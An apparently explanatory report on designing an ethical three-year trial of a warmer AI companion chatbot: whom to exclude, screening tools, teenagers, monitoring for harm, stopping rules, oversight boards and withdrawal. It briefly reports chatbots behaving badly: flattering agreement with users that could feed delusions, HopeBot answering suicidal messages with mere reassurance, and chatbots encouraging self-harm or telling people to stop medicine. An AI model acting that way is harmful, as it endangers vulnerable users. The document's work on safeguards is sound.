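The team in the example study has to decide whom to exclude before anyone signs a consent form. Excluding people with depression, psychosis or suicidal thoughts keeps them out of an experiment that might make them worse. But then nobody will know after three years how a warmer chatbot affects the people it is most likely to harm, and the company may still sell it to them.

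Reviews of earlier trials don't always help an ethics board decide who can take part. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of chatbots for depression and anxiety, left out people at risk of suicide, people with psychotic disorders and children under 14, so a board couldn't use it to judge whether to admit a suicidal applicant.

Exclusion protects people less than it seems to, because someone the team rejects can still download the company's ordinary chatbot. But the team remains responsible for its own actions. Randomly assigning a suicidal person to a more affectionate chatbot is worse than failing to stop them from finding one.

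### How recent trials chose their participants

Kirk and colleagues recruited their census-matched sample through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. In their main paper, they mention excluding people only for failing a check on attention or engagement. The results should therefore apply fairly well to the average adult, but people with severe depression may be less willing to sign up for a month of daily sessions.

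Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Beyond Her*, a study of 102 Australian adults who had already used role-play companions. Participants chatted with characters on the researchers' own platform for a week, then stopped for a week. The main text says that people could not join if they had a serious mental health condition or were in psychiatric treatment at the time. The appendix says the team excluded people with prior medical or psychological diagnoses, which is a much stricter rule. Someone who recovered from depression ten years ago could join under the first rule but not the second.

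Even so, 45 of the 102 fell into groups with raised scores for social anxiety, loneliness or depression, and 23 of them scored high on all three. The researchers used software that sorts any set of people into groups, so this isn't a clinical rate. But it does show that excluding people with a diagnosis doesn't exclude people in distress, many of whom have never seen a doctor about it.

The distressed participants may also have reacted differently. In one group of ten, depression scores fell during the week of chatting and rose again in the week without it. The rise could easily be due to chance, because the paper's test statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.04 printed beside it.

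In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau took the opposite approach and admitted only people with symptoms. They tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell further among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list. Deng and colleagues' rules would have excluded many of these participants, so exclusion can deny people a benefit as well as spare them a risk.

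Staff closely supervised participants in the Therabot trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies from the chatbot. Heinz says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that a team has to be equipped to intervene, "possibly right away".

Therabot's entry rules also show how much wording matters. The trial's public registration, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, excludes people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis and those "currently being treated for active suicidality". Read literally, the last exclusion would admit a suicidal person who was not being treated, which the team probably did not intend. A later Therabot trial, listed on TrialX, excludes anyone at moderate or high risk of suicidal thoughts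 or behaviour, whether or not they are in treatment.

### What the questionnaires measure and miss

Researchers usually screen for depression with the PHQ-8 or the PHQ-9. The PHQ-8 has eight questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, and a score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. The PHQ-9 adds a question about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

This ninth question can flag far too many people. *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* cites a study of 841 patients with depression in which the question flagged 41.1%, while a scale designed to measure suicide risk flagged 13.4%. One likely reason is that the question covers several things, so a person who is tired of living and a person who has chosen a method can both answer yes.

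The PHQ-9 question can also miss people at risk, partly because it asks only about the past two weeks. In *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth*, a study of young people with diabetes, a suicide screen called the ASQ identified 34 people as at risk, and the PHQ-9 question caught only 19 of them. The ASQ also asks about past suicide attempts, however long ago. When the researchers ignored that item, the PHQ-9 question caught 92% of the people with type 1 diabetes whom the ASQ identified, up from 60%, although only about a dozen people were left to catch. Some people at risk also don't say so when asked. *Utilizing digital predictive biomarkers to identify Veteran suicide risk* reports that many American veterans who died by suicide had answered "not at all" to the question.

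The Columbia scale goes further, using up to six yes-or-no questions to separate suicidal thoughts from intentions, plans and actions. *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia* describes a South African pilot study of an online insomnia treatment for survivors of sexual assault. The researchers gave the Columbia scale to everyone who answered the PHQ-9 question with anything but "not at all". They excluded people who reported a specific intention or any suicidal behaviour in the past three months, and referred them for help. They also excluded people who declined to answer the Columbia questions.

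Many online studies use the PHQ-8 because it leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts. *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms* explains that internet researchers often can't follow up a worrying answer straight away. Deng and colleagues also used the PHQ-8, although they had a clinical psychologist on the team. Leaving the question out is reasonable if nobody can act on the answer, but a three-year study can afford to hire someone who can. The example study should use the PHQ-9, which includes the question, and send it out when a clinician is on duty.

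Loneliness scales measure how isolated people feel. Kirk and colleagues also used the Lubben scale, which measures people's contact with family and friends. The results can differ, since some people with few friends are content. Neither type of scale measures how dangerous an AI companion would be for someone. A high loneliness score is a poor reason to exclude a person from research on companionship, but the team can use the scores to balance loneliness between the two halves of the example study.

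Delusions are harder to screen for. A very warm chatbot tends to agree with its user, which could be dangerous for someone who is starting to believe that strangers are following them. Researchers can measure how prone people are to such beliefs with the Peters Delusions Inventory, which covers 21 unusual ideas and how distressing, absorbing and convincing people find each one. But the inventory predates modern chatbots, and a sensible person could now answer yes to its question about whether computers can influence the way you think.

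Beliefs about companions are also difficult to classify. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 people who had had romantic relationships with AI as young adults. A quarter of them made statements suggesting that the companion might one day go beyond the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Many people expect to see a dead spouse again and are not considered psychotic for it. A screening score alone can't classify such beliefs, so a trained interviewer should ask how firmly the person holds the belief and what they might do because of it.

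### What happens when 2,000 people take a screening test

Suppose 2,000 people apply to join the example study, and 5% of them, or 100, are at serious risk of harm. The team uses a test that identifies 80% of the people at risk and clears 90% of everyone else.

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 190 | 270 |
| Cleared | 20 | 1,710 | 1,730 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

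The share of flagged people who are really at risk is:

80 ÷ (80 + 190) ≈ 30%

So about seven in ten of the people flagged are not at serious risk, even though the test is fairly accurate. The safe group is nineteen times as large as the at-risk group, so even a small error rate there produces many mistakes. If the team excluded everyone who was flagged, it would reject 190 people needlessly and still admit 20 who were at risk, about ten of whom would get the warmer chatbot.

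A second check reduces needless rejections. Suppose a trained interviewer talks to all 270 flagged people, which would take 135 hours at half an hour each. If the interview is as accurate as the first test and its errors are independent of the test's, it will flag 83 people, of whom 64 (77%) are really at risk. But it will also clear 16 people who are at risk, so the total missed rises from 20 to 36. The team should therefore not treat the 187 people who fail the test but pass the interview as if they had never been flagged. It could admit them with closer supervision, which would cover those 16.

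The figures also depend on where applicants come from. If the team recruited mainly from forums for people in distress and 20% of applicants were at risk, two-thirds of those flagged by the first test would be at risk. The test would also miss 80 at-risk people instead of 20.

### Giving someone a companion, or studying the one they have

These rules should be stricter when researchers supply the companion. If the team gives a lonely widower a chatbot that says it looks forward to talking to him, and he stops seeing his neighbours, the study may have caused the change. If he has already talked to a companion for two years and the team only interviews him about it, the relationship and most of its risks would exist without the study.

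Researchers who only observe people can include some whom a trial should exclude, and they need to, because those people know most about what can go wrong. Chen and Hiniker's participants said their AI companions had eased symptoms of mental illness, but they also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit. If the researchers had excluded everyone with a psychiatric history, they would probably have heard less about both.

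Observation can harm participants, since it can be painful to reread an old argument or the first "I love you". To build trust, Chen and Hiniker interviewed people before inviting them to share screenshots of important moments. Participants chose what to share and could skip any request. An observational study run this way needs to exclude only people who can't consent or who are in immediate crisis.

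Deng and colleagues' study falls between the two kinds, because experienced users tried characters that the researchers supplied. Experienced users give better-informed consent, but their experience doesn't show that they are safe, since the heaviest chatbot users also show more signs of dependence.

The example study should not randomise people who already use the company's chatbot as a companion, because half of them would find that its personality had changed. The team could instead follow a few hundred of them as a separate group without changing their chatbots. Data from that group couldn't show what warmth causes, but the study would include strongly attached people without experimenting on them.

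### Recruiting from companion communities

People with AI companions are easiest to find on the forums where they discuss those companions. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote. They followed each community's rules and informed moderators where required. After the secret University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, researchers should inform moderators even where the rules don't require it.

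Moderators can tell researchers when a post would be unwelcome, such as the week after an update changes everyone's companion. They can't consent on behalf of members, and their approval shouldn't look like a recommendation to join. Chen and Hiniker also wrote directly to people who had described their relationships in public. This reaches people outside the forums, but a stranger's message about your love life can be unsettling, so researchers should send only one message and explain how they found the person.

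Forum members aren't typical users. People who lost interest in their companion have mostly left the forum, and people who are ashamed of having one may never have posted. The example study could recruit through both forum posts and general advertising, and record where each participant came from. University staff should write the posts, which should not promise relief from loneliness because that would attract people looking for treatment.

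### Teenagers

Leaving out teenagers creates another large gap. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2025 survey in which about one in five American high school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI.

For research that it funds, the US health department normally requires a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, known as assent. If a study poses more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit, the risk must be only slightly above minimal, and the study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the children have. A study that doesn't meet both requirements needs special approval from the government. The example study would very likely need that approval, because using a warmer chatbot for three years poses more than a small risk to teenagers, and their loneliness is not a disorder.

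Researchers run shorter chatbot trials with teenagers. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* is the protocol for an eight-week trial with 13- to 17-year-olds who have depression or anxiety. It excludes anyone who has attempted suicide in the past 12 months or has suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. Each participant must also have a family member who can help plan for their safety if suicidal thoughts arise. The family requirement is a sensible precaution, but it excludes teenagers whose families can't or won't help, and they may be the ones who rely most on a chatbot.

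Asking a parent for permission can reveal an AI romance that a teenager has kept private. US rules let a board waive parental permission when requiring it would be unreasonable, as with abused or neglected children, if the researchers protect the children in some other way. For example, an independent adult could advise the teenager. A board shouldn't grant a waiver just because teenagers would prefer one.

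Teenagers also need to know who will read their conversations. If parents can see everything, a gay teenager who hasn't told his family may either stay silent or be found out. As with adults, researchers can't promise complete secrecy, because they may have to act on a suicide threat. The best arrangement is to tell parent and child together, before they sign, that parents will not see the conversations and that researchers will break confidentiality only if there is serious danger or the law requires them to report abuse. If the parent is the source of the danger, researchers must contact someone else.

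The Child Mind Institute's *New project will develop tools to study youth mental health* announces a one-year project, supported by the OpenAI Foundation, that will use young people's digital journals and chat histories with identifying details removed. It promises informed consent and ethical oversight but doesn't explain what parents will be able to see. The institute also plans to share all the data with other researchers, so families will need to know that people outside the original team may read it.

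The example study should admit only adults and check their ages. A separate observational study of a few months would be a better way to start learning about teenagers.

### Excluding people or supervising them more closely

For adults, the choice isn't only between shutting people out and treating them like everyone else. The example study could use these rules:

| Applicant | Decision |
|---|---|
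| Has a suicidal plan or intention, attempted suicide in the past 12 months, or has current psychosis | Don't randomise; a clinician refers them for help that day; they may apply again later |
| Was flagged by the first test but cleared at interview | Admit, with a named clinician and more frequent contact |
| Has past or mild depression, or is lonely | Admit |
| Already relies on the company's chatbot as a companion | Invite to the observed group |

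The 12-month limit is a matter of judgement. The South African team used three months, but its participants were getting insomnia treatment, not an experimental attachment.

Closer supervision is expensive. In the Therabot trial, staff intervened over safety 15 times among 106 people, who had access for eight weeks. At that rate, the 187 people with a named clinician would need about 516 interventions in three years, or roughly one every other day. The real number should be lower, because everyone in that trial had symptoms and most of the 187 would not be at serious risk. But if the team can't pay for a clinician to be available throughout the three years, it should exclude these people.

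Supervision can also distort the results. A weekly call from a clinician may reduce a person's loneliness more than either version of the chatbot does. The comparison between versions stays fair if both groups get the same calls, but the findings then apply to people with professional support, which most users of AI companions don't have.

The study must also include enough participants at higher risk to produce useful results about them. With 187 such people split between the two versions, it would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.2, it would need about 390 in each group. A board should ask the team either to recruit enough of them to answer the question or to state plainly that the study can't answer it. Admitting only a few to make the sample look inclusive would expose them to the risk while teaching the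 researchers almost nothing.

The team could start with 40 higher-risk participants and follow them for four weeks. It would admit the rest only if outside reviewers saw no sign of harm.

### Screening again as people change

An applicant who was well in March 2027 may lose a job or a parent by 2028, so the example study should repeat its depression and suicide questions in each three-monthly questionnaire. Because the PHQ-9 covers only the past two weeks, the team will also need other ways to notice trouble during the remaining eleven or so weeks between questionnaires.

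A study should also use the same screening tools throughout. In *Elevated rate of suicide risk in individuals with opioid use disorder*, the PHQ-9 question flagged 12.4% of participants at the start and 7.5% after six months, a difference that could be due to chance. The ASQ flagged 30.6% and 28.9% of the same group. A team that started with the PHQ-9 question and switched to the ASQ at six months would have thought the risk had more than doubled.

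A participant who no longer meets the entry rules should not automatically lose the chatbot. Losing it suddenly could hurt someone who is already struggling, and some participants would stop answering honestly once they realised that an honest answer could mean losing their companion. The team should tell participants at enrolment that a worrying answer will lead first to a conversation with a clinician, who can discuss with them whether to move to the ordinary version, add support or leave the experiment.

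## How is harm detected, and when should a study stop?

A clinician can talk to a participant about a worrying answer only if somebody has noticed it. In the example study, the team has to define harm, measure it at set times, scan conversations in between, alert a trained person, respond within a set time, report to the ethics board, and stop the study if events meet a criterion set in advance. If one step fails, the others may achieve nothing. For example, detecting a suicide threat on Friday night doesn't help if nobody reads the alert until Monday.

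### What counts as harm

Researchers call any harm a participant suffers during a study an adverse event, whether or not the study caused it. A broken leg counts, and so does a mental breakdown. They assess the cause later, because a team that recorded only the harms it already blamed on the chatbot would miss those nobody had anticipated.

Eisner, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis*, compared 32 sets of procedures and guidelines, 15 of them from trials of apps and other digital tools. They recommend sorting events with four questions:

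- Is it an adverse event?
- Is it serious?
- Is it related to the study?
- If it is related, was it expected?

The usual definition of a "serious" adverse event comes from drug trials and covers death, danger to life, a hospital stay and lasting disability. An AI companion could do a lot of harm without causing any of these. One British trial also counted suicide attempts, self-harm and incidents involving the police. The example study should also record the loss of a job, a home or a close relationship as ordinary adverse events. Many of these losses would happen anyway, but comparing the two halves of the study would show whether they are more common with the warmer chatbot.

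It is harder to judge whether an event is related to the study. Suppose a participant's marriage ends after he has talked to the chatbot every night for a year. The chatbot may have drawn him away from his wife, or he may have turned to it because the marriage was already failing. Trial investigators often rate such events on a five-point scale from "definitely unrelated" to "definitely related", and Eisner and colleagues suggest asking participants what they think. Whoever makes the final rating should not know which version of the chatbot the participant used.

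Even experienced teams often can't tell whether an adverse event is linked to the tool or the trial. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* analysed 593 reports from 18 evaluations, and the original researchers had linked only 29 of the events to either one. That low count is only mildly reassuring, because 27% of the studies didn't say whether at least some of their events were linked, and in almost a tenth of the reports it was unclear what had happened to the participant.

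Researchers should list the harms they expect before the study starts. Only one of the trial procedures that Eisner and colleagues reviewed named expected harms, which included brief distress after an interview and irritation with notifications. The example study's list should include sadness when conversations end, since the British trial of warm and cold chatbots found it. Listing a harm doesn't make it acceptable, and the team still has to count it.

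A team also needs to define how much a participant must worsen before it records an event. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management*, the protocol for a trial with female veterans in Britain, sets two thresholds on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Staff record an event if a woman's score moves from "mild" or "moderate" to "severe", or if her answer about suicidal thoughts rises to "more than half the days" or worse.

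These thresholds are clear, but they miss some signs of harm. On the usual scoring, "severe" starts at 20 out of 27, so a rise from 14 to 20 would count but a rise from 10 to 19 would not. New suicidal thoughts on "several days" would not count either. The example study could instead record any rise of five points or more and any new suicidal thoughts.

Without such a rule, a team can report no adverse events while some of its participants get worse.

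### How often do trials look?

Most trials of digital mental health tools publish little about harm. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 studies of self-help tools for young people. Twelve of them described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported adverse events as an outcome.

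*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Two had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, but none of the 21 defined what an adverse event was. One of the two logged a message about a hangover, while the other counted bad medical advice from the chatbot, so their totals are not comparable.

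Some teams plan to look for harm and then don't publish what they find. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* cites a review of 23 registered trials in which 69% had published a statement about identifying adverse events, but only 26% gave the number of events in their main findings. Lack of guidance is part of the problem. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, 94% of the experts surveyed agreed that the field lacks clear guidance on what to collect, when and how.

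A study may also report no adverse events because its researchers did not look hard enough for them. Of the 18 studies in *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults* that reported on adverse events, half reported none. In the other half, events affected between 2% and 11% of participants. When a study reports no adverse events, an ethics board should ask how the researchers would have detected them.

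Some people get worse in any study, so finding participants who got worse doesn't prove harm. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* found that 6.7% of people deteriorated across 13 groups of app users, a rate no higher than in the comparison groups. The example study therefore needs its ordinary-chatbot half to interpret what happens in the warmer half.

### Why a silent button proves little

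The British trial had better safeguards than most. Every conversation included a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical faults. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants educational material in weekly debriefs. When the study ended, they explained its aims and provided resources on relationships with AI. About 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

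These are sensible precautions for a four-week trial, but the lack of reports through the button is weak evidence that nobody came to harm. In the same trial, 23% of people showed the pattern that may be an early sign of dependency. Understandably, none of them used the button to report it, because a little more sadness each Friday doesn't feel like an injury, and pressing the button would have ended a conversation they wanted to continue. The 176 people who started chatting but left before the final session could not press it after leaving.

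Munir and colleagues point out that people using self-help tools may struggle to recognise or report a bad experience, and that no therapist is there to notice it. Someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends may think of the chatbot only as good company.

Researchers therefore have to ask participants about harm. Eisner and colleagues describe finding adverse events in six ways, which are noting what participants mention unprompted, checking their questionnaires, reading their medical notes with permission, asking their clinicians, asking open questions, and going through a checklist. For tools used without a therapist, they advise adding phone calls or online surveys. The example study could include two open questions in each three-monthly questionnaire, one about unwanted experiences with the chatbot and one about any effect on the participant's health or daily life. A university employee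 could also phone every participant once a year, which would take 500 hours at 15 minutes a call.

Asking participants more questions can itself cause harm. According to *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, tracking symptoms can make people anxious, draw their attention to symptoms and leave them feeling guilty when they forget to do it. Eisner and colleagues add that for people with psychosis, greater awareness of symptoms can set off a fear of relapse that speeds up relapse. These risks are a good reason not to send a daily mood survey to 2,000 people in a three-year study.

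### What 2,000 people can't reveal

Suppose the example study ends and not one of its 2,000 participants has suffered a particular serious harm, such as a suicide attempt. As in the British trial, the risk could still be above zero. If each person's risk over the three years is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 2,000 times. The highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is:

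(1 − *p*)^2,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%

So the true risk could be as high as about one in 667. If the company gave the chatbot to a million people, as many as 1,500 could suffer that harm over three years. For the warmer version alone, tested on 1,000 people, the upper limit on the risk is twice as high. The calculation also assumes that the team knows what happened to everyone, including those who stopped answering.

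Comparing the two versions is harder still. Take a serious event that happens to one person in 1,000 each year:

1,000 people × 3 years × 1/1,000 = 3 events in each half

If the warmer version doubled the risk, the team would expect six events in that group and three in the other. But even if both versions were equally risky, nine events would split at least that unevenly about half the time. The study would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the doubling by the usual statistical standard. To have an 80% chance, it would need roughly 8,000 people in each group.

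Common harms are much easier to detect. If 67 of the 1,000 people with the ordinary chatbot deteriorated, which is the rate in the app trials, the study would almost certainly detect a doubling. The monitoring plan should therefore rely on statistics for common problems such as worsening depression. For the rarest and most serious events, people have to examine each case, because a pattern could take several deaths to appear.

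### Scanning conversations

When questionnaires are three months apart, software can check conversations for signs of danger in between. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression talked to a chatbot for two weeks while software checked their messages for signs of harm to themselves, to others or from others. Each alert went to a clinician, who read the conversation within two hours and decided whether to phone.

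The software raised ten alerts, and none led to a call. Five concerned self-harm, but the participants had written about things like panic attacks, a loved one's death or feeling like a burden, not suicidal thoughts. The team expected false alarms because it had set the software to be very sensitive. But the number of alerts doesn't measure how many worrying messages the software missed, and there were few emergencies to find because the researchers had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts.

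With a median of seven sessions each, the participants had something like 875 sessions, so about 1% set off a false alarm. If everyone in the example study had one conversation a day and the software made the same proportion of mistakes:

2,000 conversations × 1% = 20 false alerts a day

That is 7,300 alerts a year. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than three hours a day, which a small team could manage. Keeping the team attentive would be harder. If one conversation in 10,000 revealed a real emergency and the software caught every one, staff would see one genuine alert every five days, among about 100 false ones. The team should add test alerts to the queue to check that people are still reading carefully.

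A two-hour limit also has to apply at night and at weekends, when many people talk to an AI companion. The veterans' trial allows one working day to record an event. That may be fast enough for a questionnaire score, but it is far too slow for a message about taking an overdose.

People can watch every conversation in a small study. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched all 100 patients' conversations with a medical chatbot live, using safety criteria fixed in advance to decide when to step in. In the example study, watching 2,000 ten-minute conversations a day would take about 42 people working eight hours each. Olisaeloka and colleagues think reviewing every message by hand is unlikely to work on a large scale, and favour software that picks out conversations for people to check.

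The software that detects harm should be separate from the companion. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe how HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. A very warm companion tends to agree with its user, so it would be even less reliable at deciding when to call for help.

### Noticing reliance as it grows

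Unlike an overdose threat, which can appear in one message, unhealthy reliance usually builds up over many that look harmless. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could detect this reliance. They studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, and listed 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or has weakened the person's own judgement. They looked separately for signs of actual harm.

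At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. A system that flagged users at the first sign of reliance would therefore flag most of them, usually without any visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns that recur and combine. Freely available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, though examples of some behaviours came from so few people that the results may not hold for others.

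The researchers also removed, by hand, 41 histories that consisted only of role-play. Software in the example study would have to recognize role-play automatically, so that a clinician doesn't phone a participant who wrote "I can't live without you" as a character in a vampire story.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang and colleagues argue that harmful reliance can develop too quickly for ordinary safeguards, such as the right to leave, to be enough. They propose study chatbots that watch for signs of harm, guide people towards disengaging if the risk becomes too high, and alert researchers during the session. The chatbots could take milder steps first, such as suggesting a break or reminding someone to contact a friend.

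The real-time alert is the best part of this proposal because it lets a person decide what to do. Asking the companion to create distance is riskier. If a chatbot that has said for a year that it looks forward to talking suddenly recommends a break, a lonely person may feel rejected. Nobody has yet shown that such guidance works, and it would also alter the experiment. If people with the warmer version got more of these messages, the study couldn't separate the effects of warmth from those of the messages.

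In the example study, the message should come from the university, use the same neutral wording for both versions, and offer a conversation with a clinician. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed one system that blocked people from using the app when it detected a safety concern. Doing this with a companion could be dangerous, because it would remove someone's main source of comfort during a crisis.

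### Does monitoring intrude too much?

People tell AI companions things they would not tell a researcher, and scanning those conversations for signs of harm means that somebody may read them. A participant could reasonably accept software that looks for suicide threats and still object to a stranger reading about her sex life.

Good design can reduce the intrusion. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers, so no conversations went to an outside AI company. The example study could do the same, show clinicians only the flagged message and a few messages around it, and record who views them. The company's product and marketing staff should have no access to alerts. Some intrusion would remain, because the team can't safely give someone an experimental companion for three years without a way to notice an emergency. People who can't accept that shouldn't join.

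Knowing about the scanning may also change what people say. Someone who fears a phone call may avoid mentioning suicide, and the software would then miss the person it is most important to find. Donated conversations can't show how large this effect is, because their writers didn't know that researchers would analyse them. The team could roughly estimate it by comparing what participants tell a clinician in the yearly call with what they typed in the same month.

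Kirk and colleagues found that people were slightly more comfortable telling a warm chatbot personal things. If participants using the warmer version in the example study trigger more alerts, they may be more distressed or just more open. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of which version is safer, and the team should use the questionnaires for that comparison.

The other objection is that calling reliance harmful can impose one view of a good life, in which human friends always come first. A housebound man who talks to a chatbot every evening and feels better for it may resent a clinician who treats this as a symptom. People also rely on spouses, churches and dogs, and no one monitors that reliance for harm.

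Nguyen and colleagues accept much of this. They say attachment to an AI can be meaningful and isn't a problem in itself, and they analyze reliance and harm separately. A monitoring team can follow the same principle by asking about consequences the participant would also regret, such as lost sleep, missed work, or failed attempts to cut down. This won't catch everyone, because some people don't see how a relationship is harming them. But removing the chatbot from everyone who seemed too fond of it would do more harm than good, so when participants show signs of reliance, the team should talk with them and leave the choice to them.

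### Rules for one person

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, for halting one participant's exposure or the whole study. Fixing it early matters because researchers who have spent two years on a project, and a company that has paid for it, will find reasons to carry on. The example study could use these rules for individuals:

| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A participant reports a suicidal plan or attempt, or threatens someone | A clinician phones within two hours; the warmer version stops unless a sudden change would add to the danger | The clinician |
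| The chatbot encourages self-harm or tells someone to stop a prescribed medicine | The company switches the person to a safe version at once; a clinician phones within two hours | The clinician on duty |
| A questionnaire shows new suicidal thoughts | A clinician phones the same day | The clinician, with the participant |
| A depression score rises by five points or more | A clinician phones within two working days and offers support or the ordinary version | The participant, with advice |
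| Heavy use continues for two weeks alongside lost sleep, missed work or failed attempts to cut down | A clinician offers a conversation within a week | The participant |

The numbers are judgement calls, and the ethics board may want different ones. Someone who stops using the warmer version should stay in the follow-up if they agree, because otherwise the team will not learn what happened to the people who did worst.

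### Rules for the whole study

The team should also fix thresholds in advance for reviewing, pausing and ending the whole study.

The example study can detect common harms by comparing its two halves. Suppose that at one of the three-monthly checks, 67 of the 1,000 people with the ordinary chatbot have depression scores at least five points higher than at the start. If the number among those with the warmer version reaches 91, the gap is about two standard errors, which should prompt a review within two weeks. (The standard error measures how much such figures vary by chance.) At 105, the gap is about three standard errors, and the warmer version should be paused for everyone.

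The team needs the higher threshold for a pause because it will check about 12 times. If it paused whenever the gap reached two standard errors, it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of pausing at some point even if the versions were equally safe. A needless pause matters because it takes away a chatbot that up to 1,000 people may have grown attached to.

Rare, grave events need rules that don't depend on statistics:

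- After any death or suicide attempt that may be related to the chatbot, independent reviewers meet within three days and decide whether to pause.
- If the chatbot encourages self-harm in two separate conversations, the company withdraws that version the same day until it has found and fixed the cause.
- If reviewers conclude that the warmer version probably caused a death, the experiment ends.

The study should also pause if the monitoring fails. If clinicians miss the two-hour limit for more than one in 20 urgent alerts in a month, or the team loses contact with a fifth of the participants in either half, nobody can be confident that participants are safe. The team should have two weeks to fix the problem before the warmer version stops.

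### Who should decide?

Neither the company nor the researchers should make these decisions alone, because both have reasons to want the study to finish. Medical trials often give the task to a data monitoring board, a group independent of the researchers that examines results for signs of harm as they come in. Eisner and colleagues include such a board among those who can check whether an event is related to a study and who can receive reports of serious events.

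For the example study, the board could have five members, including a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who has had a close relationship with an AI companion. None should have worked for the company. They would see the results for each version separately, while the researchers who interview participants would not. The board should meet every three months, after each questionnaire, and receive reports of serious events within a day.

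The ethics board would get the same reports of serious events and a summary of each meeting. It can suspend or end its approval, but it usually meets too rarely and sees too little of the data to notice a growing gap between two groups. The data monitoring board should therefore be able to order an immediate pause, and the contract with the company should require the company to comply. Only the ethics board should be able to allow a restart.

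The company should remain free to stop sooner if it believes people are in danger, but it might also be tempted to stop just before an embarrassing result becomes clear. The contract should therefore let the university keep following all 2,000 people and publish what it finds, even if the company withdraws the warmer version.

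## What happens when a participant leaves or the study ends?

Even if the warmer chatbot never triggers a stopping rule, researchers will eventually take this companion away from everyone they gave it to. Some people will lose it when they leave the example study early, and the rest will lose it when the experiment stops at the end of February 2030.

### Three things a participant can stop

A participant who says "I want to stop" may mean that she wants to stop using the chatbot, stop answering questionnaires, or stop researchers using the data they already have. A man who stops using the chatbot because his wife dislikes it may be happy to keep answering questionnaires. If the team treats every request as a complete withdrawal, it will lose touch with people who would have let it check on them, so a university employee should ask about each of the three separately. Withdrawing data also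 raises the problem of deleting records.

A participant who refuses all questionnaires and monitoring should not keep the warmer version of the chatbot, because it isn't safe for the team to run an experiment on someone it can't observe. The participant could switch to the ordinary chatbot as a customer instead.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, show how a study can let people take part in only some of it. They paid people $30 for an interview about their AI romances, then offered up to $30 more for an optional diary. Thirteen of the 16 accepted, and the other three kept the full $30 for the interview.

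### Why "you can stop at any time" is a weaker promise here

Under the Common Rule, researchers must tell participants that they can leave at any time without a penalty and without losing benefits they were already entitled to. Access to an experimental chatbot isn't one of those benefits, so researchers could keep this promise and still shut off the chatbot the day a participant leaves, even if it has become that person's closest confidant.

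A participant in the example study who had become attached to the chatbot would lose a companion by quitting, whereas someone who quits a trial of memory exercises loses only the exercises. The remedy is to make access to the chatbot independent of the study, so that anyone who leaves can keep the ordinary version and its memory of them. Participants who had the warmer version would still lose that warmth, but this is a smaller loss than losing the chatbot altogether.

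Some participants will want to be kept from returning to the AI. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 posts from Reddit communities where people discuss AI companions. One person had quit by following strict rules, including "no 'one last message'" and no replacement character. A participant like this needs the team to lock the account. The participant and the team could also agree on a waiting period, such as a week, before staff restore access on request.

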